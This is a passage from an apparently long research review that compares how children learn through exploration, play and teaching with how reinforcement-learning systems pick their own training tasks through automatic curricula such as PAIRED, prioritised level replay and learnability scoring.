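Later work supports the link between surprise and exploration. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds watched someone draw balls from two boxes that each held many colours. The infants spent more time reaching into the box from which all the balls drawn were the same colour. In their own work, Perez and Feigenson found that infants lost their special interest in a toy that had passed through a wall once they saw the wall had a hole in it. *Surprise-Induced Learning*, a publication list from Feigenson's laboratory, includes a 2025 paper by Cao and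 colleagues that extends the effect of surprise on learning to violations of social expectations, though this is not an independent replication.

According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists still disagree about whether distinctive visual features alone could make infants look longer at impossible events. The experiment with the hole in the wall is evidence against that idea, because infants who had seen the same odd event behaved differently when they were given an explanation for it.

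### Learning to walk

Earlier studies of infant walking usually encouraged babies to follow a straight path. Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, found that the babies kept wandering off it. "They're not goal-directed the way researchers assume they are," she told Popular Science. So for *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), she and her colleagues let infants aged 12 to 19 months play freely in a room with toys, stairs and a small slide, and counted their steps. The sample included more than 130 infants in the playroom and another 15 at home, according to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*.

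The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, mostly in short bursts along winding paths. Those who walked better also walked more and fell less. Practice may have improved their walking, or better walkers may have wanted to walk more. Novice walkers covered more ground than expert crawlers and fell about as often, which may explain why infants who already crawl well start walking.

This much trial and error is possible because falls disrupt babies so little. Watanabe (2020), in *Common Ground*, reports from a talk by Adolph that in 91% of falls neither the baby nor the caregiver reacts, and that babies usually return to what they were doing within two seconds.

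Infants don't need a destination to start walking. In *It's the journey, not the destination* (2019), 15-month-olds in a room without toys walked as much as those in a room full of toys meant to encourage movement. Caregivers were present but did not interact with them. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors* describes related observations in which infants usually stopped in the middle of the floor and often came across objects when they were already moving. But it also reports that infants directed more of their behaviour at particular targets as they learned to move, so they can evidently pursue goals too.

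There is some evidence that this experience helps infants adapt. *Learning to Move* reports that experienced infants adjust to new constraints on balance and movement while sitting, crawling, walking or "cruising" (moving along while holding on to something). The benefit is specific to each posture. In experiments Adolph published in 1997, experienced crawlers had learned to slide safely down steep slopes. After they began to walk, she put them at the top of a steep slope in their old crawling position. About half the time they stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and the experimenter had to catch them.

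Crawling experience therefore helped infants judge which slopes they could manage by crawling, but not which they could manage by walking. These studies show that infants can acquire an adaptable skill without assigned tasks. Because they don't compare free practice with practice that adults planned, we can't tell whether the freedom made the skill more adaptable.

Infants' bodies also influence the order in which they learn. In *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*, Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues review studies in which infants wore head cameras. As infants gain new ways to move, they see a series of quite different sets of scenes. Smith and colleagues suggest that this order, which neither infants nor their parents planned, may help learning in many areas.

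### Making easy tasks harder

Children at play often do things that seem pointless even as a way to learn. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) studied one such habit, making easy tasks harder. In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each fetched a pencil from one room and a sticker from another, one to help the experimenter and the other as a game. Some pencils were in a cup within easy reach, and others were high on the wall. The stickers were in a box at the centre of a spiral path on the carpet.

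When helping, most children took the easy option. When playing, most reached or jumped for the pencils on the wall, or followed the spiral. One child went round the spiral five times, and at one point put the stickers back to go round again.

Chu and Schulz then gave children a search task. A ball might be in a single drawer or in one of twelve, or a music button might be on a toy with two buttons or eight. Children searched once for a practical purpose, such as finding a ball to roll down a ramp, and once as a game of hide-and-seek. The researchers repeated this experiment with new children and added a group of three-year-olds.

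| Task and age | Chose the harder option for a practical purpose | Chose the harder option in play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching, 4–5 years | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Searching, 4–5 years | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching (repeat), 4–5 years | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, 3 years | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

About three-quarters of the older children could say which search was easier, so most of them understood the task. They also didn't behave at random, since children who took the spiral path kept closely to it and most of those who chose eight buttons pressed them in order. The three-year-olds usually picked the larger search even when the search had a practical purpose, and they couldn't reliably say which one was easier.

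The experimenter used the words "play" or "game" in the instructions, so the children may have been showing what they thought those words meant. Chu and Schulz accept this possibility but doubt that it explains the results, because the children made up their own constraints on the spot. Adults still chose what to fetch or find and supplied the spiral and the high pencils.

Chu and Schulz conclude that neither outside rewards nor intrinsic rewards for learning fully account for human play. They suggest that inventing a problem gives people a reason to come up with ideas and plans they would not otherwise have had. The entry on play in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this possibility speculative. The experiments recorded how children played but did not test whether the play helped them later.

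### Choosing between tasks

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 adults choose what to learn in an online game. The game had four families of cartoon monsters, and participants guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

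Everyone tried each family 15 times and then chose freely for 250 rounds. Each participant was paid one dollar, regardless of performance. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no learning goal. The table shows how each group divided its free choices.

| Monster family | Expecting a test | No learning goal |
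|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, plus an irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Expecting a test led people to take on harder families and learn somewhat more. Of the 196 people who expected one, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who had no goal. But expecting a test also drew people to the random family, where they spent more than a third of their rounds and could learn nothing.

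Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as a weighted sum of the participant's success rate over the last 15 guesses and their learning progress. They measured learning progress as the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. For more than 70% of participants in each group, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two measures. The instructions changed how people responded to their success rate. Those expecting a test tended to prefer families they were getting wrong, while those without a goal tended to prefer families they were getting right. The average weight on learning progress was about the same in both groups.

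Sensitivity to progress also seemed to help people avoid the random family. Of those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to high error rates. These groups were based on how participants chose to play, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The study also measured success on families that participants had already practised, so it tested learning rather than adaptation to something new.

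Four-year-olds choose in a similar way. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. The characters followed predictable but noisy patterns, and children could switch to a different character whenever they liked. The children favoured characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Children who cared more about progress also learned better, but this too is a correlation within the same game.

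### Does exploring early help later?

Any learner has to divide its time between trying unfamiliar options, which may turn out better, and using the best option it already knows. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues on evolutionary grounds that childhood is a protected period for exploring, before people have to pursue goals efficiently. Young children are impulsive, unfocused and unpredictable, and these traits may be useful while they have a lot to discover and many years to use what they learn.

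*Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* cites studies in which children and adolescents explored more than adults did and, as a result, learned more about the structure of their environment. This knowledge could help them if the rewards in that environment later changed. Free exploration may also depend partly on adults who provide a stable home. In *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, children who reported a more unpredictable childhood were less likely to choose the more informative option in a game, both in the main study and in a replication, though neither study can show that unpredictability was the cause.

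de Boer and colleagues followed children for long enough to look for a later benefit. They measured how closely each infant's looking followed information gain at eight months, using the task with the reappearing shapes, and gave the same children an intelligence test at three and a half. Infants whose looking depended more on information gain tended to have higher IQ scores, and the benefit may be confined to those who were especially curious. Fast thinking is an obvious alternative explanation, but earlier work by the same group linked infants' processing speed to a different measure of looking and not to this one.

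The final sample was only 60 children, mostly from white, middle-class families, and 93% had at least one parent with a higher education. The researchers adjusted for parents' education, but inherited differences or other features of the home could still affect both curiosity and IQ. They also departed from their registered plan in three ways, including replacing a straight-line model with one that allows curves. An IQ test measures performance on a standard set of problems, which is at best a rough guide to how a child would manage in an unfamiliar environment.

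An experiment can avoid the problem of inherited differences by giving only some children a choice. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes one by Begus, Gliga and Southgate, in which 16-month-olds chose between two unfamiliar objects. Having a choice made them more likely to imitate what an adult then did with the object they had picked. The experiment didn't test whether choosing also helps infants cope with objects they have never seen.

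## How much do children depend on teaching, and do findings about them carry over to machines?

The infants in Karen Adolph's playroom chose where to walk, but adults had built the room and put the toys in it. Adults also show children how things work, and evolution has shaped children's bodies and brains. If children owe much of their adaptability to this outside help, their example is weaker support for AI systems that set their own tasks.

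### A lesson can stop a child from looking further

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy built from coloured pipes. The toy had four functions that were hard to spot. One tube squeaked when pulled out of another, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes contained mirrors that reversed the child's face.

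The experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways. She told some children that she would show them how her toy worked, and made it squeak. She did the same for others but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group she acted as if she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. She showed the fourth group nothing the toy could do. She then encouraged every child to work out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

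| Introduction | Playing time | Different actions tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught, then interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| "Accidental" squeak | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The taught children stopped playing sooner, but this doesn't fully explain why they tried less. Even in the first minute, they tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups.

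Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this from a model of an ideal learner. The learner updates its belief in a hypothesis h after seeing a demonstration d by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

The term P(d | h) depends on whether someone chose the demonstration or came across the function by accident. A helpful teacher who knows the toy chooses the demonstration that will most raise the learner's belief in the true hypothesis, so a teacher who knows of two functions should show both.

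Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that a toy only squeaks or that it squeaks and lights up, and then sees it squeak. If an adult set off the squeak by accident, the squeak was equally likely with either kind of toy, so the chance that the toy lights up stays at 50%. Now suppose a teacher made it squeak, and that teachers who know about a light fail to show it only one time in ten. The chance that the toy lights up falls to 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9%. The child then has good reason to stop looking for other functions, and misses one only if the teacher left it out.

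The model also explains why the interruption mattered, since a teacher who breaks off might have had more to show. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after seeing the adult teach another adult. Another child probably knows about as much as the children listening, so a lesson for that child is also evidence of what they need to know.

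### How much depends on the form of the lesson

*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) repeated part of this experiment with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy. It added a condition in which the child explored until they had found one function. The adult then took the toy away and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children then found an average of 1.09 of the other three functions. Children who heard the same comment after an adult's demonstration found an average of 0.72, the same figure as in the original study.

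Compared with children who just played, only those who had both the demonstration and the comment tried significantly fewer actions and found fewer functions. However, when Zsoldos and Király pooled the conditions, the comment was associated with fewer kinds of action overall (5.1 against 6.1). They also replaced ten children in the exploration conditions who were unwilling or unable to find a first function, which probably left better explorers in those groups.

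An adult's wording can also affect whether children copy or explore. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes a study in which children were more likely to copy pointless steps after hearing "this is how we do it" than "this is how she always does it". Zsoldos and Király cite evidence that an adult who asks an open question can pass on information without discouraging further exploration. According to *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years*, children whose parents ask more questions and give fewer directions tend to explore in more varied and efficient ways, though this is a correlation.

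### Teaching a method that few children find alone

A child can discover what a toy with four functions does by playing with it, but some useful skills are much harder to discover by chance. Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, studied one such skill, designing a fair experiment by changing only one thing at a time. A child who rolls a golf ball down a steep, smooth ramp and a rubber ball down a shallow, rough one can't tell which difference mattered.

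In one experiment, researchers asked 112 children, mostly aged eight to ten, to find out what affects how far a ball rolls. Half of them watched an experimenter set up good and bad comparisons and explain why each was good or bad. The other half kept designing their own experiments with the same equipment, and got no examples, guiding questions or feedback. The results exclude eight children who already knew the method. Of the remaining children, 40 of the 52 who were taught (77%) then designed at least three fair experiments out of four, compared with 12 of the 52 who were not (23%).

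A week later, a different experimenter asked all the children to criticise two flawed science-fair posters, one about table-tennis balls and one about memory. This tested adaptation because the children had to apply what they knew to unfamiliar experiments. The score was the number of valid criticisms they made.

| Group | Children | Poster score | Score without comments on controlling variables |
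|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, mastered the method | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Discovery, mastered the method | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Taught, did not master it | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Discovery, did not master it | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Klahr and Nigam found no significant difference between the two groups of masters and concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it. But children did not become masters at random, so the 12 who worked out the method alone may have been unusually able. With so few of them, the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

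The children were randomly assigned to get the lesson or not, so comparing everyone in each group is safer. Weighting the averages in the table by the number of children gives 11.5 for the taught group and 10.2 for the discovery group, or 7.0 and 6.6 without the comments on controlling variables. The lesson more than tripled the number of children who mastered the method, but had a much smaller effect on how well the whole group handled new material a week later. Klahr and Nigam also cite an earlier experiment in which taught children still did better than untaught ones after seven months, on a test of designing experiments in quite different settings.

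Dean and Kuhn (2005), in *Is Developing all about learning to control variables*, object that one short session gives students little chance to learn by discovery. They cite studies in which students developed such skills without direct instruction after repeatedly encountering the same kind of problem. They accept that this is slow, but argue that it ideally teaches students more about when and why to use a strategy.

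### What the pooled studies show

*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined 164 studies of children, adolescents and adults. Learners who had to discover the material without help scored, on average, 0.38 within-group standard deviations lower than those who received explicit instruction (Cohen's d = −0.38, from 108 studies). If scores follow a bell curve, the average unassisted learner would rank at about the 35th percentile of the instructed group.

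The result reversed when discovery came with help, such as feedback, hints or requests to explain an answer. Assisted discovery did better than the alternatives (d = 0.30, from 56 studies), but these included unassisted discovery as well as ordinary teaching, so the figure doesn't measure its advantage over teaching alone.

Both effects may be overestimated. The disadvantage of unassisted discovery was d = −0.67 in leading journals, but −0.24 in less prominent journals and −0.01 in unpublished work. The advantage of assisted discovery also disappeared in unpublished work, where d was −0.54. Journals may be more likely to publish striking results, or the unpublished studies may differ in other ways.

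For young children, the closest equivalent of assisted discovery is guided play. An adult sets up a playful activity with a learning goal and steers with questions and hints, while the child has some choice over what to do. Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues (2022) reviewed 39 studies in *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* and pooled results for 12 comparisons. Guided play did better than direct instruction on early maths skills (0.24 standard deviations), knowledge of shapes (0.63) and switching between tasks (0.40). It also did better than free play on spatial vocabulary (0.93, with a wide margin of error from 0.10 to 1.75). The other eight comparisons, which included literacy, self-control and social skills, showed no clear difference.

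This evidence for guided play is weak. Each favourable result came from two or three studies, and Skene and colleagues rated 38 of the 39 studies at high risk of bias. They also found signs that studies with unfavourable results were missing. The LEGO Foundation, which has an interest in play, funded the review.

In nearly all this work, including the discovery conditions, an adult had chosen the goal. Children in Klahr and Nigam's discovery group could choose their experiments, but the researchers had fixed the subject and the test. So these studies mostly measure whether a learner reaches a known goal faster with or without help. Bonawitz and colleagues measured what children found beyond what they had been taught. Instruction can help learners reach a known goal and still make them discover less beyond it, and a learner preparing for unknown environments needs some of both abilities.

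### Help just beyond present ability

The best-known account of when help is useful comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, an extract from *Mind in Society* (1978), he defines the "zone of proximal development" as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with an adult or a more capable peer. The zone contains abilities that are still maturing.

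Suppose two children can add single digits but can't yet add 27 and 15. With a hint about carrying the ten, one manages it and the other doesn't. They would score the same on a test of what they can do alone, but the first child is ready for a lesson that wouldn't help the second. An algorithm that chooses tasks from a learner's unaided success rate would also miss this difference. It can find tasks of medium difficulty, but Vygotsky's zone of proximal development also depends on who is available to help.

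Meerkats, like humans, adjust the difficulty of tasks for their young. *Natural pedagogy* (Csibra and Gergely, 2009) describes how adult meerkats bring pups dead, disabled or intact scorpions, depending on how well the pups can handle prey. The pups learn by practising, but the adults set the difficulty and so provide what this report calls a curriculum.

### Are children born ready for teaching?

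Meerkats set up practice for their young, but Csibra and Gergely argue that only humans use communication to pass on general knowledge. If someone shows you how to open a milk carton, you learn how to open cartons of that kind from a single example. Learning the same thing by watching would usually take many examples, and some of the steps might look pointless. Csibra and Gergely propose that humans evolved a system for this, which they call natural pedagogy, and that infants come prepared for it in three ways:

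- They attend to signals that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact and the sing-song speech that adults use with babies.
- They expect such signals to refer to something. Six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze towards an object if the adult had first made eye contact or spoken to them in this way, but not otherwise.
- They tend to treat what the adult communicates as generally true. When 18-month-olds saw someone express a liking for an object while addressing them, they expected other people to like it too. If the person wasn't communicating with them, they took it as one person's taste.

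In one of their examples, an adult makes a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. Toddlers usually put the mouse in the house without making it hop. But if the adult says beforehand that the mouse lives in the house, they copy the hopping more often. They already know where the mouse belongs, so they infer that the hopping is the point of the demonstration.

Anthropologists often report that adults in traditional societies hardly teach. Csibra and Gergely reply that this is true of verbal explanation and formal lessons, but that the same reports describe demonstrations, feedback and apprenticeship. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes teaching as rare among hunter-gatherers after infancy and early childhood. Citing the toy experiment, it suggests that too much instruction might make children less flexible, when people with a mobile way of life need to adapt quickly. This is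 plausible, but nobody has compared groups that differ only in how much they teach.

Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants respond to teaching but doubts that they inherit a special adaptation for it. For example, newborns look longer at faces that look at them, but in those experiments the faces with direct gaze also had larger dark patches where the eyes were, so newborns may have preferred them because they looked more like faces. Many other animals also react to eye contact. Heyes concludes that humans inherit general tendencies to bond with others and learn from them, and that, building on these tendencies, children learn to respond to teaching by growing up among people who teach.

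### What infants know before any lesson

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that children's head start is mostly knowledge. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, propose that human thought rests on four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Each system is evolutionarily old and appears early in childhood. In *Precis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her 2022 book, Spelke lists at least six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

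Spelke also thinks that children learn very little through explicit teaching, and she gives built-in structure a larger role. Stahl and Feigenson's experiments show how such structure could guide learning. An infant who sees a toy pass through a wall is surprised, and explores the toy, only if it already expects solid objects to block each other. Without such expectations, everything would be about equally surprising, so surprise would be a poor guide to what deserves attention.

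Researchers have not settled how much of this knowledge infants inherit and how much they learn in their first months. Either way, a child who "explores freely" at eleven months already has some knowledge to build on.

### Does evolution do the work of a designer?

A defender of externally specified objectives can go further and argue that every learner has had them. Evolution gave children hunger, fear, curiosity and an attraction to other people. On this view, a designer who writes a reward function for a machine is doing what evolution did for children.

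Some evidence suggests that having an effect on the world is rewarding in itself. Heyes describes experiments in which newborns repeated whatever they had just been doing if a short, neutral speech sound followed it, even though the sound didn't feed or comfort them. Similarly, newly hatched quail chicks are more likely to approach a mother's call if they have heard it in response to their own distress calls, even when the call comes from another species. In both cases the reward is intrinsic in the sense used here, and neither the baby nor the chick chose it.

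But the analogy conflates evolution with a child's learning. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants over many generations, but no child receives a score for this while learning to walk. Instead, the child has drives and expectations that tended to help its ancestors reproduce. Evolution is therefore more like a search for a good learner than like the reward inside a training run. Researchers can run such a search on a computer, and agents with evolved rewards come up again later.

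Evolution also has no intentions, whereas a designer wants the machine to do something, and can check whether it does and change the reward if it doesn't. Nobody intended people to like sugar, and nobody could revise that taste when sugar became cheap. So the success of evolved drives in children is no reason to expect a machine with similar drives to do what its owners want.

The analogy shows that a learner needs some starting point it didn't choose, but not that someone has to specify success on each task. The drives Heyes describes are very general and leave the infant to find out which actions have effects. She disagrees with Csibra and Gergely about how specific the rest of the inheritance is. If infants inherit a dedicated system for learning from teachers, evolution has shaped their learning in some detail. But if they inherit only general social tendencies, a few broad preferences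 and a rich culture may be enough.

### What the child evidence licenses about AI

Children show that a learner can acquire skills such as walking without anyone assigning the tasks or rewarding each success. But they do so with a human brain and body, evolved drives, early expectations and adults who help. Their example doesn't show that a neural network with random starting weights could do the same if left alone with a curiosity reward, or that it would adapt better than one trained on well-chosen tasks.

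Children are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Learning progress is one, and another is the proposal by Smith and colleagues that the changing scenes infants see as they learn to move form a helpful curriculum. The work on teaching adds a third, that demonstrations may narrow what a learner tries later. But a machine could narrow its behavior for a different reason. The taught children seem to have inferred that a knowledgeable adult would have shown them everything. An agent trained only to copy demonstrations becomes narrow because its training rewards copying, regardless of what the demonstrator knew.

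The interrupted lesson could distinguish between these explanations. Children explored more when the demonstration was interrupted, although they had seen the same squeak. A simple imitation learner given only the recorded movements would get the same data in both cases, so it would behave the same way. A language model given a description of the interruption might respond as the children did, since it has learned from text written by people who make such inferences. Matching behaviour on the basic task would therefore be weak evidence that a machine and a child learn in the same way.

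To measure how much a feature of children's learning would benefit a machine, researchers have to train machines with and without that feature, keep everything else the same, and compare the results on held-out tasks. Experiments on children can't measure this. To test the value of developmental order, for example, researchers can train identical networks on infants' head-camera video in its original order, in reverse and shuffled. If the network trained on the original order does best, the order itself has helped. If all three do equally well, any benefit comes from the content of the video. Comparing infant video with some other video wouldn't separate the effect of order from the effect of content.

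Direct comparisons between children and artificial agents are hard to interpret because they start with different knowledge. A four-year-old who enters a simulated maze already knows about walls, doors and other people's intentions, and has had four years of practice at exploring. An agent that starts from scratch has none of this, while a language model has been trained on far more text than any child has read. If the child does better, the cause could be a better way of exploring or better prior knowledge. Researchers can vary a machine's prior knowledge and rerun its training, which they can't do with a child, so some ideas about childhood may be easier to test on machines.

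## How can a learning system choose its own training tasks?

In an automatic curriculum, a "teacher" program proposes tasks, a "student" program trains on them, and the student's results influence what the teacher proposes next. People design both programs, but they don't have to decide the order of the tasks in advance.

The order of training tasks matters most when they build on each other. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of tasks in which a student can learn each task only after mastering the one before. If the chain has 100 tasks and the teacher picks at random, about 99% of the practice goes to tasks that the student has already mastered or can't learn yet. An early system, *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), trained an agent in Minecraft to find a target in up to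 four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that practised only the hardest layout made no progress, and one that practised a random mix improved slowly. The system's automatic curriculum did about as well as a handwritten five-step curriculum.

### Unsupervised environment design

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the standard formal version of this loop. Developers supply an environment with some features left open, called free parameters (θ). In a maze, θ might be the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. Fixing all of them produces one "level". The teacher is a function Λ that takes the student's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels. The student trains on levels drawn from Λ(π), which changes its policy, and Λ is then applied to the new policy.

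Most teachers give each level a score U(π, θ) and favour levels with high scores. In the simplest case, every level always gets the same score, so the teacher samples levels at random without using any information about the student. This is domain randomisation, which engineers often use to train robots in simulation. But randomly placed blocks rarely form a maze.

If a teacher instead chose the levels on which the student gets the least reward, it would soon learn to make levels impossible by walling off the goal, and the student would learn nothing from them.

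### Regret, estimated from two students

Dennis and colleagues proposed that the teacher maximise regret:

Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected total reward and π* is the best possible policy for that level. An impossible level has zero regret because even the best policy earns nothing there. A level the student has mastered also has zero regret.

Nobody knows the best policy for every level, so their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second student. It calls the student that people want to train the protagonist and the second one the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

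1. The teacher builds a level by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both students attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the antagonist's best attempt earns 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.6. When faster solutions earn more, the antagonist gets a higher return on an easy level than on a hard one. The teacher therefore maximizes regret by choosing the easiest level that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, though here the protagonist gets no help during the task.

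Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret across all levels if this game reaches an equilibrium in which the teacher and antagonist respond to the protagonist as well as they jointly can. Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. In practice, protagonists solved two unfamiliar human-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts, while students trained with domain randomisation never solved either. But Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in car racing, the PAIRED teacher often exploited accidental differences between the students by building simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

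### Replaying levels that went better than expected

Prioritised level replay (PLR) selects training levels without a trained teacher. It generates levels at random, scores the student's performance on each, and stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer for further practice. It also revisits levels the student hasn't seen for a while, since their scores may be out of date.

In the "robust" version by Jiang and colleagues, the student trains only on levels from the buffer. It still attempts new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. The student learns from less data but does better on unfamiliar mazes and tracks. The method also gains an equilibrium guarantee like PAIRED's, provided that the scores measure true regret.

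In practice the scores are approximations. The usual one, positive value loss, uses the student's own prediction V(o) of how much reward will follow observation o. At each step k, the prediction error is

δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ)

where rₖ is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. The score for an attempt of length T is

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ)

where λ determines how much later errors count. Suppose that γ and λ are both 1, and that the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The inner sum is then the final reward minus the prediction at step t. If the student expected 0.3 throughout and succeeded, the score is 0.7. If it failed, the score is 0, because the formula ignores disappointments.

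This score works well only if the student's predictions are accurate. Let p be the student's success rate on a level and v its constant prediction, so the average score is p(1 − v). If the student predicts its chances correctly, v equals p and the score is p(1 − p), which is highest for levels it solves half the time. But suppose the student can't tell levels apart and predicts 0.5 for all of them. A level it always solves then scores 0.5, and a level it solves half the time scores 0.25, so the teacher favours levels the student has already mastered.

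*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a problem of this kind in a simulator for robot navigation. The researchers collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates (p) from 0 to 1. Positive value loss correlated only weakly with p(1 − p), and it often gave solved levels high priority. A second common score, the student's highest past return on a level minus its current prediction, did not correlate with p(1 − p). The researchers suspect that poor predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't easily tell how hard a level is.

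### Scoring learnability directly

One solution is to measure the student's success rate p on each task and use p(1 − p) directly as the task's learnability score. The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to reinforce, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the student is on the task.

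The Sampling for Learnability algorithm, with its default settings, tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. It draws half of each training batch from these and generates the other half at random. After 50 rounds of training, it repeats the test. The method needs a clear definition of success on every level and simulators fast enough to make the extra testing practical.

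### Scoring progress

Learning progress can be computed from success rates as well as from prediction errors. Kanitscheider and colleagues kept two running averages of the success rate for each task, a fast one and a slow one that smooths the first:

LP = |p_fast − p_slow|

Averaging over too short a period mostly picks up noise, while too long a period misses recent changes. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned a large share of its tasks. They prevented this by using the absolute value of the change in performance, so that declines counted too.

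Their agent had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. With this curriculum, it learned to obtain 82 of them more than 5% of the time, compared with 17 when the teacher chose tasks at random. Part of the gain came from an extra reward for collecting items the agent couldn't yet obtain reliably, which also helped when the teacher chose at random. The researchers plotted one run of each version because runs were expensive and they had found little variation between them.

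When levels vary continuously, for example in the height and spacing of obstacles, a teacher algorithm rarely proposes the same level twice. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) therefore compared the reward on each new level with the reward on the most similar earlier one. The teacher favoured regions where this difference was large, but still chose 20% of levels at random in case progress had become possible elsewhere.

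### One example with four tasks

Suppose a student faces three ordinary mazes and a T-shaped one. In an ordinary maze, the student gets a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the T-maze, the goal is on the left or the right, and the student can't see which. It gets +1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one. These rewards follow an example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024). Suppose also that the student's success rate on maze B was 0.04 a little earlier and its other success rates have not changed.

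| Task | Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | True regret | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze A | 0 | 0 | 0.90 if solvable, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Maze B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| T-maze | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Maze C | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.045 | 0 |

The student can only guess in the T-maze, so its average reward is 0. A policy that happened to suit the level would earn 1, so the regret is 1, and practice can't lower it. The regret of an ordinary maze can't exceed 0.9, so a teacher that always picks the level with the highest regret will keep proposing the T-maze, and the student will get no practice on maze B, where it is improving.

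Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. When they gave robust PLR the exact regret of each level, it trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the student had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed which lever was correct, while others hid it and had rewards and penalties ten times as large. The teacher concentrated on the levels that hid the answer, where guessing succeeds about 1.5% of the time, so the student never learned to use the answer when it was visible.

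Their remedy is to train on the highest-regret levels first, preserve the student's behaviour on them, and then choose only among levels that the student can tell apart from them. They designed these experiments to cause stagnation, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because approximate regret scores are so inaccurate. However, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*. In Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks, PLR kept prioritising levels with low learnability.

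Selecting tasks by learnability score also favors the T-maze, because a half-mastered task and a coin toss get the same score. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a less artificial example. An agent in Minecraft can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent has a success rate of 0.2 and a learnability score of 0.16, which is higher than maze B's.

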